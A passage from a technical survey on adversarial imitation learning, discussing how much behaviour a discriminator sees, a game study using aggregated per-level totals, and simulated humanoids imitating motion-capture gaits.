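The discriminator can also receive a longer stretch of behaviour. Zhu and Wang note that some methods give it pairs of consecutive states, but two steps are too few to reveal most habits in the order of actions. The discriminator can detect a robot that mixes the routes round the pillars only if its window reaches from one pillar to the next.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a driving policy that plans its next 20 steps at once. One branch of its discriminator receives the current situation, and another receives the whole plan. A discriminator like this could learn to reject a plan that overtakes on the right and then swings left if both happen within the 20 steps, but it cannot compare one plan with the next.

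At the other extreme, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, reduce a whole run to seven numbers. They recorded 25 people playing a turn-based shooting game and kept only totals for each level, such as shots fired, stabs received and healing powers used. The discriminator compares these totals with the policy's and gives a single reward at the end. The policy receives random numbers at the start of each level so it can play in different styles.

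Totals over a whole trajectory can show patterns that are not visible in single steps. At the two pillars, a driver always goes up either 0 or 2 times, so a robot that goes up once is easy to spot. But totals do not record order unless someone adds a feature for it, such as whether the window came before the door.

The program matched the players' distribution more closely than an earlier method, which rewarded it for hitting given targets, on six of the seven totals and tied on the other. Without the random numbers, the match was worse. The program also came close to the players' average distance to the enemies, which it had not trained on, with 8.5 against their 8.3. However, it won only 66% of games on the training levels, while the players won 89%. On a new level, it won 56% and they won 91%. The program had picked up much of the players' style without their ability to win, because none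 of the seven totals included the result of the game. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees about behaviour beyond the totals.

### Ways of moving, judged by eye

A gait shows in almost every time step, so a one-step discriminator should pick it up more easily than a preference for certain routes. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid with 56 motorised joint movements on recordings of people. The recordings contained poses but no actions, and the people's bodies were built differently from the humanoid's.

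In Merel and colleagues' experiments, the arms moved jerkily when the discriminator received every joint angle. The movement improved a great deal when it received only the body's speed, rotation and acceleration and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. Some policies learned to walk like a drunk or a chicken from single clips of about ten seconds, though not every clip worked. Merel and colleagues had no objective measure of success and judged the results by watching them, so it is unknown how much of each person's gait the policies reproduced.

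They also trained one policy to run straight, veer left or veer right, using less than ten seconds of recordings. Both the policy and the discriminator received a label for the required behaviour. This avoids InfoGAIL's weakness, because a discriminator that receives the label can penalise a step that belongs to another style. At the two pillars, it would output 0 if a robot labelled "up" went down at the second one. However, someone has to label the demonstrations.

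The humanoid also learned to get up from the floor, with a small extra reward for having its head at standing height. Many training runs produced policies that got up reliably, but some of these then fell over and got up again in an endless loop. Matching visit frequencies may have encouraged this, because the recordings mostly show people in the process of getting up. A humanoid that gets up once and then stands for the rest of a long run spends a far larger share of its time standing than the people in the recordings did.
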